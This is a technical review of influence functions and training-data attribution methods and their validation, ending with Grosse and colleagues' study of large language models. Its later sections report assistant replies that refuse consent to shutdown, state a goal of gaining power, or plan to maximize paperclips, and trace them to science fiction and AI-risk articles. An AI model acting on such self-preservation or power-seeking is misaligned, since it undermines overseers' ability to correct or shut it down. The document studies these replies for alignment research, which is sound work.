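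Bae and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual changes under three procedures, using a tenth of the MNIST digits. The rank correlations were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
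| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The table supports the conclusion of Bae and colleagues that the estimates and retraining measure different quantities, but some of the agreement with the PBRF follows from how they defined the PBRF. They found that heavier damping reduces the linearization and solver errors while widening the proximity gap. In the example above, setting λ to 1 raises the estimate from 75% of the PBRF to 88%, and moves both further from the true effect of 0.333. With enough damping, the agreement would be almost perfect for any network, regardless of the effect of retraining. A high correlation with the PBRF is good evidence that an algorithm computes its formula correctly. This is useful to people who design approximations, but a user also needs to know whether the PBRF measures the effect they are interested in.

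The PBRF is useful for some questions, such as which training examples are mislabeled. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their training digits and ranked the images by each one's effect on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence estimates closely followed the PBRF. They compared these rankings only with random inspection, so the test doesn't show that either one beats inspecting the examples with the highest loss.

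A developer tracing the source of a disposition wants to know what the model would have been like without certain texts. The PBRF instead starts from a model that already has the disposition and penalizes changes to its outputs. Suppose a few texts taught a model to flatter, and it now flatters even on other training prompts whose example responses are frank. If the developer retrained without those few texts, the frank responses would pull the model away from flattery. The PBRF replaces those frank responses with the model's own flattering outputs, which discourage it from changing. It could therefore understate how much the few texts mattered.

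A less prominent experiment by Bae and colleagues gives better support for the estimates. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels the effect of training for longer without penalizing changes in the outputs. On four small datasets, the influence estimates had correlations of 0.52, 0.92, 0.73 and 0.69 with this difference, compared with 0.24, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.05 for ordinary continued training. So in small networks the estimates partly predict the effect of actually removing an example, but the effect of further training hid much of this relationship in the earlier comparisons.

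Leave-one-out retraining is itself an imperfect standard because it is noisy and, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, can miss group effects. If a model learns the same habit from a hundred similar texts, removing any one of them may change nothing.

### How long the predictions last

Schioppa and colleagues examined what happens to an influence estimate as training continues. They considered two training runs that are identical except that one example has slightly more weight in one of them. After the first step, the parameters of the two runs differ a little. Their gradients at the next step then differ too, which adds to the difference in parameters, and so on. Schioppa and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the runs:

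distance ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

S is the sum of the step sizes so far, C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The influence formula requires the distance to stay proportional to ε, but the exponential allows the distance to grow far beyond that.

This is a worst case, so they measured the distance directly. They gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training BERT on sentiment classification and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the same data order and the same random numbers in both runs. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The rates they fitted to the slower phase were between 30 and 130, so in that phase the distance doubled each time S increased by about 0.005 to 0.023.

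Because of this divergence, their predictions for BERT became less accurate after a few steps. Their predictions for the ResNet were never as good and worsened steadily. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps on reweighted data, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. This fits Bae and colleagues' observation that stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty on distance. In both accounts, the estimate describes a small adjustment to an existing model.

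Schioppa and colleagues used small adjustments to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabeling random examples of the same class, but with the ResNet the success rate was only 2% higher on average. The BERT result shows that the scores can identify examples that are useful for changing a model's current behavior, but it doesn't show that those examples caused the behavior.

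### Randomness between training runs

Schioppa and colleagues held the random choices in training fixed, but these choices usually vary between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means predicting how that distribution would change if an example were missing.

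Removing an example might shift the average output or alter its variance. The Wasserstein distance reflects both changes, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. A different example had the largest effect on the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would change the variance of an output but leave its average nearly the same, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

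They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose deleting an example shifts an output by 0.01 on average, and the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the shift with a standard error of half its size would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The difference between two single runs would be mostly chance, so even a perfect estimate of the average shift would predict it poorly. But the averaged comparison by Nguyen and colleagues showed that noise can't account for every failure.

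Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a justification for influence functions that does not require the loss to have a single minimum. They start from unrolled differentiation, which calculates the effect of an example's weight by differentiating through every step of a training run. They prove that if the run settles into a local minimum with suitably shrinking steps, the result converges to the influence formula plus a component that lies along flat directions of the loss and depends on the run's history. For a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the outputs.

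This proof is compatible with the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured. The proof concerns an infinitesimal change in an example's weight and a training run that converges, while the experiments made finite changes and did not train to a minimum. The proof also assumes that the curvature in every direction is either zero or above some minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component along the zero-curvature directions. Both assumptions are doubtful for large networks, which have many nearly flat directions. The experiments used only small models.

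The distributional view particularly suits forecasting, because a developer cannot know before training which of the possible models a run will produce. The data can determine at most how likely each disposition is.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also use a distribution over models, but theirs surrounds a single trained network. They give each nearby set of parameters θ a probability proportional to

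exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²)

This distribution is called a local posterior. It favors parameters with a low training loss that are also close to the trained ones, and γ sets how close. The Bayesian influence of a training example z on an output f is then

BIF(z, f) = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

where the covariance is over parameters drawn from the local posterior. If f is the loss on a query and the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight lowers the query loss. In practice, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, recording the losses as they go. They never compute or invert a Hessian, so flat directions do not make the formula undefined.

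If the local posterior is approximately a normal distribution, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The remaining terms include the curvature of both losses. However, the Bayesian influence is still a rate of change with respect to the example's weight, so it can mispredict the effect of deleting the example entirely. For the four numbers, with no γ and a query at 3, it predicts that deleting the 10 will lower the average test loss by 1.47, and the ordinary formula predicts a drop of 1.5. The average loss over the posterior actually rises by 0.04.

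Kreer and colleagues measured the Bayesian method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet of about 2 million parameters. It matched EK-FAC, which approximately inverts a large network's Hessian with little compute, scoring slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both methods beat TRAK and a plain product of gradients, but EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method.

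The results for language models are less complete. In a fine-tuning test on a Pythia language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's local posterior. They did no retraining on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but showed that the method links individual words with their translations and synonyms, such as "She" with "elle". For the largest models, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training passages against 18 queries. The evidence that the method is accurate therefore comes from a small image classifier rather than from the large language models on which it was shown to be fast.

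The speed advantage also depends on the size of the job. Each random draw requires running the model on every training text and every query. EK-FAC requires a large initial computation, which it can reuse for many queries. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues list limits of about 50 million tokens (words or word fragments) and models of about 3 billion parameters. They also list the choice of settings, which include γ, as an open question. Because γ is part of the definition of the local posterior, changing it changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate. Damping causes the same problem for the PBRF.

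### Influence that changes during training

A Bayesian influence function can be calculated at any point in training, because it does not require a minimum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used this to follow the influence of examples over time. Their theory treats learning as a series of transitions between ways of solving a task. During a transition, the local posterior is split between an old solution, with probability p, and a new one. The covariance between two examples' losses then has an average part from within each solution and an extra part equal to

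p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average losses on one example under the old and new solutions, and b₁ and b₂ are those on the other. The extra part is largest when p is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. It is also large enough in some cases to reverse the sign of the total.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of plants and animals. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helps the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions for the sparrow worse. Retraining without the dog example and tracking the losses over time gave the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also tried removing examples for short periods only,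 and the loss changed most when the period coincided with the peak in influence.

Similar changes appeared in Pythia models. At first, training on opening brackets helped the models predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to influence each other strongly after about 128 training steps. That influence grew until around step 30,000 and then declined. This matches earlier research on when Pythia models develop the circuit that copies such patterns. In a small language model, giving these patterns more weight during training just as the circuit began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

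These are simple features of text, and nobody has shown that the influence of data on flattery or deception follows the same course. The theory also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and its connection to ordinary gradient descent remains unproved. Still, the sign changes are a problem for any method that uses a single checkpoint. Scores from the finished model can miss an example that mattered only early in training, and scores from an early checkpoint, which a developer might use for a forecast, can have the wrong sign for the finished model. Summing scores over the whole run avoids relying on one checkpoint, but Lee and colleagues warn that opposite effects from different stages might cancel, hiding the example's effect at each stage.

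## Making the computation fit large language models, from 2023

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image networks with about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Many of them worked at the AI developer Anthropic, whose summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), explains that they did this because the behavior they wanted to study, such as role-playing, appears only in large models.

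The exact formula requires far too much storage and computation to use at this scale. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 4 million terabytes, and inverting the matrix directly would take roughly 10²⁷ operations. The formula also requires a gradient for every training sequence. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would be as expensive as pretraining the model, which cost millions of dollars, and that a naive procedure would incur that expense again for every query.

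Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian first saves some work. The result is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, which researchers can compare with the gradients of as many training examples as they like. They therefore multiply by the inverse Hessian once per query instead of once per training example.

### How EK-FAC shrinks the Hessian

EK-FAC uses a series of approximations to make even that one step computationally feasible. Researchers had developed it to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to influence functions for language models.

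It starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For a language model, this matrix is an average that is easy to estimate. To estimate it, researchers run the model on a training text, draw each next token at random from the model's own predictions instead of using the real one, and compute the gradient for those draws, called a pseudo-gradient. Multiplying the pseudo-gradient's entries in pairs and averaging over many texts gives the estimate.

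EK-FAC then treats layers as independent, which sets every matrix entry that links two layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

A single block is still enormous, so the next approximation splits it into two small matrices. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has one weight for each pair of input and output. For one token, the pseudo-gradient of a weight is a × g, where a is the value of the input and g is the slope with respect to the output. The curvature entry for two weights is therefore the average of a₁a₂g₁g₂. EK-FAC first approximates this as

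average(a₁a₂) × average(g₁g₂)

as if inputs and slopes were unrelated. All the input averages fit into an M × M matrix A, and all the slope averages into a P × P matrix S. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S and stands in for the whole block. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the small matrices need inverting.

However, inputs and slopes are often related. For example, a layer with one weight might have input a = 3 and slope g = 1 for half the tokens, and a = 1 and g = 3 for the rest. The true curvature, the average of a²g², is 9. The approximation multiplies the separate averages of a² and g², which are both 5, and gives 25. If large inputs came with large slopes instead, the true curvature would be 41, but the approximation would still give 25. The eigenvalue correction addresses this error by keeping the directions that A and S define but measuring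 the curvature along each one from the pseudo-gradients, which gives the correct value in both cases.

In a language model, the gradient of a weight adds up contributions from every token in a sequence, and these contributions can be correlated. Grosse and colleagues used the same step to handle this. They treated the tokens as independent when estimating A and S, but used the full sum when measuring the eigenvalues.

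They set the damping for each layer to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue. For one layer, the product of the damped inverse and the query gradient v is

Q (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀ v

where Q contains the directions, Λ the corrected eigenvalues and λ the damping. Read from right to left, this rotates the query gradient into EK-FAC's directions, divides each component by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back. The product of this result and a training sequence's gradient is the layer's share of the score, and the shares add up to the total.

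A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, a plausible size in a model with several billion parameters, shows how much this saves.

| Stored for one layer | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 67 million | 0.27 gigabytes |
| Full curvature block | 4.5 quadrillion | 18 million gigabytes |
| A and S | 285 million | 1.1 gigabytes |
| EK-FAC (A's and S's directions, plus eigenvalues) | 352 million | 1.4 gigabytes |

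EK-FAC stores about 13 million times fewer numbers than the full block, but it still takes 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved more memory by splitting A and S each into two independent blocks. In a test on an 810-million-parameter model, this split changed the scores only slightly.

### The accuracy lost at each step

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the error from each approximation in networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of digits. In an eight-layer network after 1,000 passes through the data, switching to the Gauss–Newton Hessian caused less than 0.1% of the total curvature error, and treating the layers as independent caused 8%. The Kronecker factors caused 51% even with the eigenvalue correction, and omitting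 the correction caused the remaining 41%.

The harm to the scores was not always proportional to the error in the curvature. Treating the layers as independent caused only 8% of the curvature error but nearly half of the loss in agreement with retraining. Early in training, most of that loss came from the Gauss–Newton step, which caused only 3.5% of the curvature error. Better curvature generally gave better scores, and EK-FAC beat K-FAC, the version without the eigenvalue correction. But Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the correction in small GPT-2-type language models and left it out, so the ranking may not carry over from digit classifiers to language models.

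### Gradients for millions of sequences

EK-FAC makes the inverse-Hessian product fast to compute, so most of the computing time goes into training gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried to reduce this time by filtering the sequences with TF-IDF, a search-engine score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. For each query, they kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores and computed gradients only for those. The filter is fast, but it excludes text that resembles the query only in meaning. If two queries have different influential sequences, the filter might be the reason.

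Grosse and colleagues instead handled many queries at once. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so they could compute it once, compare it with every query and discard it. This requires holding all the processed query gradients in memory together, and each is as large as the part of the model under study. They therefore compressed each layer's query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 column-times-row products. For the layer in the table, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The compression hardly changed the influence scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, and it let them hold hundreds of queries in memory.

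They still could not search all the pretraining data. By extrapolating from the highest scores, they estimated that about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the word filter found, at least for most queries. They scanned at least 10 million, each 512 tokens long. This was only a fraction of the data, and they thought they had probably missed some sequences with even more influence.

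### Validation and omissions

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the PBRF because checking them by retraining would have taken too much compute. Even *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate scores by retraining.

Grosse and colleagues began with small networks for two regression tasks and three image datasets, where they could compute the PBRF accurately. For each of ten test examples, they scored 500 random training examples and correlated the scores with the PBRF. They then did the same for five queries to the 810-million-parameter language model, approximating the PBRF with many training steps. In every case, scores from EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as those from LiSSA, the slower stochastic method that Koh and Liang had used, and both did better than a plain product of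 gradients. Grosse and colleagues plotted the correlations but did not state them in the text, and they described the agreement as close. They did not run this comparison on their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters.

The scores also cover only part of each model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP layers, which contain most of the parameters, and acknowledged that they had probably missed some patterns. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still computes influence only through the MLP layers.

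Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, used a tiny language model to test the effect of leaving attention layers out of the influence calculation. These layers had 25% of the parameters analyzed but contributed 14.5% of the influence. Leaving them out lowered the rank correlation with a more exact calculation from 0.61 to 0.52.

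Leaving out fine-tuning is a more serious limitation for anyone studying dispositions. Many of the queries were replies from a fine-tuned assistant, including one in which it objected to being shut down, but Grosse and colleagues computed their influence scores on pretrained models smaller than the assistant. The scores can therefore suggest which texts made such a reply possible, but they cannot explain why the assistant gave that reply rather than another, which may depend mostly on fine-tuning.

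### Other methods and what they discard

Gradient similarity, the simplest alternative, takes the dot product of the query gradient and the example gradient, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. Many versions also divide each gradient by its length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. The method discards information about how tightly the other training data constrain the parameters. This made a visible difference in the 810-million-parameter model. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 for gradient similarity.

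LiSSA keeps the whole Gauss–Newton Hessian but never writes it down. It starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

where α is a step size and each step estimates G from a fresh batch of training data. After enough steps, α times r approaches the damped inverse times v. With a single parameter, a damped curvature of 0.5 and α = 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on toward the right answer, 2. If the curvature is 0.001, the right answer is 1,000, and after 1,000 steps LiSSA has reached only 633. Stopping early therefore discards much of the contribution of flat directions. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of steps. The whole process also starts again for each query.

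In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) argue that LiSSA's reputation for being impractical comes partly from badly chosen settings. They show how to derive the step size, batch size and number of steps from the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues. Their code can run LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 GPUs. They recommend about 1,000 steps for Llama 1 7B and about 2,000 for Mistral 7B.

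Those figures assume a damping of 5, which they chose for demonstration. They measured a mean eigenvalue of about 0.00008 for Mistral, so at most about 115,000 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. In all the other directions, the damping is larger than the curvature, and LiSSA weights them much as gradient similarity would. Lowering the damping to 0.1 would require about 50 times as many steps.

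LiSSA becomes more accurate with more computation, but EK-FAC has built-in errors that more computation doesn't remove. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. They used EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature to rescale each step of a LiSSA-like method, so that flat directions no longer converge so much more slowly than steep ones. This took hundreds of steps rather than thousands and improved agreement with retraining. They also found that low-curvature directions are essential to good estimates, which is an argument against both heavy damping and stopping LiSSA early.

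DataInf uses a formula for the inverse instead of computing it in repeated steps. The curvature matrix is an average over training examples, and DataInf inverts each example's damped contribution separately, then averages the results. This is fast but approximate, because averaging before inverting generally gives a different answer. Suppose two examples contribute curvatures of 0 and 4 in some direction, with a damping of 0.1. The correct inverse is 1/2.1, or 0.48, but the average of the two inverses is 5.1. *HyperINF* (2024), which proposes a rival method, warns that DataInf's error could be large in large models.

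Random projection shortens the gradients. TRAK multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, turning billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand, and estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients. It also averages over several models trained on different subsets of the data. LoGra, a method from 2024, shrinks each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, which suits the Kronecker structure. Both methods let users store the shortened gradients and reuse them for later queries.

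Researchers usually justify projection with a theorem that random projections roughly preserve distances between points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that this is not enough, because influence depends on an inverse. Without damping, the projected gradients must have at least as many numbers as the curvature matrix has non-flat directions, which is typically about the number of training examples. Below that size, the error has no general limit. With damping λ, the necessary size depends on the effective dimension:

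Σ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ)

where λⱼ are the eigenvalues. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above the damping and hardly at all if it is far below. With a damping of 0.1, directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.001 have a combined effective dimension of about 1. Heavy damping makes projection safe because it has already reduced the role of most directions. With light damping, far more directions count, and Grosse and colleagues doubted for this reason that low-dimensional projections would work well.

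### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Bao and colleagues addressed the fine-tuning gap with a formula that covers both stages of training. They assume that fine-tuning finds the parameters θ_ft that minimize

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and θ_pt are the pretrained parameters. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so a small shift in θ_pt has to produce a shift in θ_ft that satisfies

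(H_ft + αI) Δθ_ft = α Δθ_pt

The ordinary influence function supplies the shift that a pretraining text z causes in θ_pt. Putting the two together gives, apart from constant factors,

∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

where H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians for the two stages, which Bao and colleagues approximate with EK-FAC. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature c, a fraction α/(c + α) of the pretraining effect survives. If α is 0.0001, that is 1% when c is 0.01 and half when c is 0.0001. Pretraining data can thus continue to shape a disposition wherever the fine-tuning data place little constraint on the parameters.

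The distance penalty is the weak point, because developers do not normally fine-tune with one. Bao and colleagues defend it by showing that fine-tuning changed the weights of two models by no more than 8% of their overall size. The parameters therefore stayed close to their starting values, but this doesn't show that they reached the minimum of the penalized loss. Grosse and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning is hard to analyze because many parameter settings fit the data, and which one training reaches depends on the optimizer.

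In a test on a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, the two-stage formula was better than the ordinary one at finding the sentences that stated a fact, though far from perfect. Its advantage nearly disappeared at a higher damping of 0.0001.

### Costs and tools

Bao and colleagues also timed several methods on their tiny model, which had about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analyzed. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries. Their reference method was conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that avoids EK-FAC's approximations.

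| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC saves enough on each query to make up for its setup by the fifth. TRAK scores low partly because it averages over several models, while the reference describes only one. EK-FAC's score of 0.61 is the best in the table, but its results still differ considerably from the calculation it is meant to approximate. Kreer and colleagues also found that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

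Several open-source packages now do these calculations. *dattri* (2024) collects many methods, with benchmarks for comparing them on models up to the size of the smallest GPT-2. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC and works on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a library from the research group EleutherAI, spreads the work across many GPUs. Its users can store gradients on disk for later queries or score the training data in a single pass, which avoids storing them but requires choosing the queries in advance. If they fine-tuned the model using an adapter, a small set of added parameters, they can also limit the calculation to those parameters.

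Bergson can build a query gradient from many responses, which is particularly useful for studying dispositions because no single sentence captures them. A user samples responses to a prompt and has another language model score how strongly each one shows the disposition. Bergson then combines the responses according to their scores.

Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to unrolled differentiation that they have enough compute to run. Unrolled differentiation needs checkpoints saved during training, but the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final one, so users of those models can apply it only to fine-tuning they run themselves. Compute also limits the use of less demanding methods. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and still scored only a sample of 5 million sentences.

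### What agreement with the PBRF establishes

The comparison by Grosse and colleagues is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA. EK-FAC computes the damped influence formula about as accurately as LiSSA in small networks and in one language model with 810 million parameters, and it takes far less time when there are many queries. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the evidence is extrapolated from the 810-million-parameter one, which is about one sixty-fourth the size and did not have the extra split in the layers.

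The correlations also come from randomly chosen training examples, but a researcher tracing a behavior reads only the top few sequences out of 10 million. A method can rank typical sequences well and still put the wrong ones at the top. Grosse and colleagues noticed that some of their top sequences looked irrelevant and got nearly all their influence from a few tokens. They used a rule of thumb to mark these sequences as spurious, but left open whether the algorithm had made errors or the influences were real.

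Grosse and colleagues did not examine how well the PBRF captures actual training. They expected their method to miss changes that depend on many parts of a network changing together, such as when a new circuit forms or the model reorganizes what it has learned. If a disposition develops this way, even an exact PBRF could identify the wrong training data.

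## The finding that influential text becomes more abstract in larger models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues applied their method to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and read the texts that scored highest. The most influential texts tended to share words with the query in the smallest model and to share its theme in the largest. Anthropic described this as perhaps the most striking trend in the results. If the trend is real, a behavior such as resisting shutdown could come from texts that a keyword search would miss.

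### From shared words to shared themes

One query came from a conversation in which a person told an early AI assistant that it had to be shut down and asked for its consent. The assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning and would prefer to continue existing. In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news article about an Israeli governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing".

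In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks its departing crew why they cannot stay. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both share with the assistant's reply a wish to go on living, though few of their words appear in the query and the second does not involve AI.

Other queries showed a similar contrast. The scores below estimate how much one more copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the completion, so a score of 1 would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7.

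| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Score | Influential text, 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects a deal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Complaint about parody containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on designing safe objectives for AI agents | 0.126 |
| Joke answer about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
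| Word problem about selling clips | Court case about clips on an elevator | 0.411 | Worked calculation of average numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | The letters A, B and C, repeated | 0.149 | Binary search code in Java | 0.015 |
| Plan for making a large number of paperclips | The word "paper", repeated | 0.910 | Article on AI that might seek to preserve itself | 0.075 |
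| Assistant states that its goal is to gain power | Text about hacking game servers | 0.229 | Article on machines that might disable their off switches | 0.088 |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics lesson that names the index | 0.122 | Economics quiz that names the index | 0.055 |

The last row is an exception to the trend. For simple facts, even the smallest model's influential texts often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

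The smaller model's text also has the higher score in all seven rows, by a factor of between 2 and 27. A text about Nickelback could raise the probability of the joke answer thirteenfold in the smallest model, perhaps because that model gave the band's name such a low probability. The satire would raise it by only 10% in the largest model.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries over between languages. They took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English sequences again. The scores for the translated queries were close to zero in the smallest model and rose gradually with model size.

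In the largest model, the degree of abstraction depended on the layer. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the influence through the top or bottom third of the layers, the most influential texts matched the query's wording. The middle third gave more thematic matches. For the inflation query, the most influential text for these middle layers discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without naming the Consumer Price Index.

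### Role-play, memorization and word order

The shutdown, paperclip and power-seeking replies all resemble the behavior of a misaligned AI, and Grosse and colleagues asked where that behavior came from. For the paperclip and power-seeking queries, the largest model's influential texts were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions in its training data rather than reasoning that survival or power would serve some goal. They considered the evidence weak, because an ability to plan could come from many texts, none of which would rank highly on its own.

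The imitation did not look like copying, since they found no near-identical sentences in the training data for typical assistant replies. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six queries using famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the most influential sequences always contained the passage itself.

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the data but spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences (100,000 texts in a scan of 10 million) held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, so no single text accounted for more than a small part of a reply.

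One result fits poorly with the idea that large models generalize abstractly. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts about a fictional country and measured their influence on the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded texts stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the statement made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name rather than from the fact that Pfaff was president.

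Order also mattered for translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training text had an influence score of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, barely more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers handle words it has already read and its upper layers handle words it is about to predict, so learning about a name in one position does not update what the model has stored for the other. They add that this finding is about influence functions, and that full training might generalize across word orders in ways a local approximation misses.

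### How well the evidence supports the trend

Grosse and colleagues show influential texts for the smallest and largest models side by side for eight queries, and say the pattern was among the most consistent they saw. They did not always print the top-ranked text. For the largest model, the friends calculation ranked second, the Java code third and the article on self-preserving AI fourth. The texts ranked above the first two were still about mathematics or code, so the selection probably did not create the contrast, but it does make the examples look neater than the full rankings.

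The researchers judged abstraction mainly by reading the sequences. They also hired crowdworkers to summarize the top sequences for seven queries and explain how each related to its query, without telling them where the sequences came from. The workers found most of the sequences relevant. This supports the influence scores in general but doesn't establish abstraction, because a text can be relevant by repeating a phrase or by sharing a theme. The translation test comes closest to an objective measure, since an English text is very unlikely to influence a Korean reply through shared words, but it covered only two queries and ten sequences for each.

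No one retrained a model to check these results. The check against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) covered only the smallest of the four models, so it did not test the influence estimates for the larger models, where influential text shares themes with the query.

Estimation error probably doesn't explain the whole trend. A less accurate method can reduce the overlap in words, as gradient similarity did for the inflation query, and the 52-billion-parameter model needed an extra approximation, so some of its missing overlap might be error. But this kind of error should produce irrelevant texts, and it is hard to see how it would select satire for a satirical query. Influence across languages also increased with size among the smaller models, which did not use the extra approximation.

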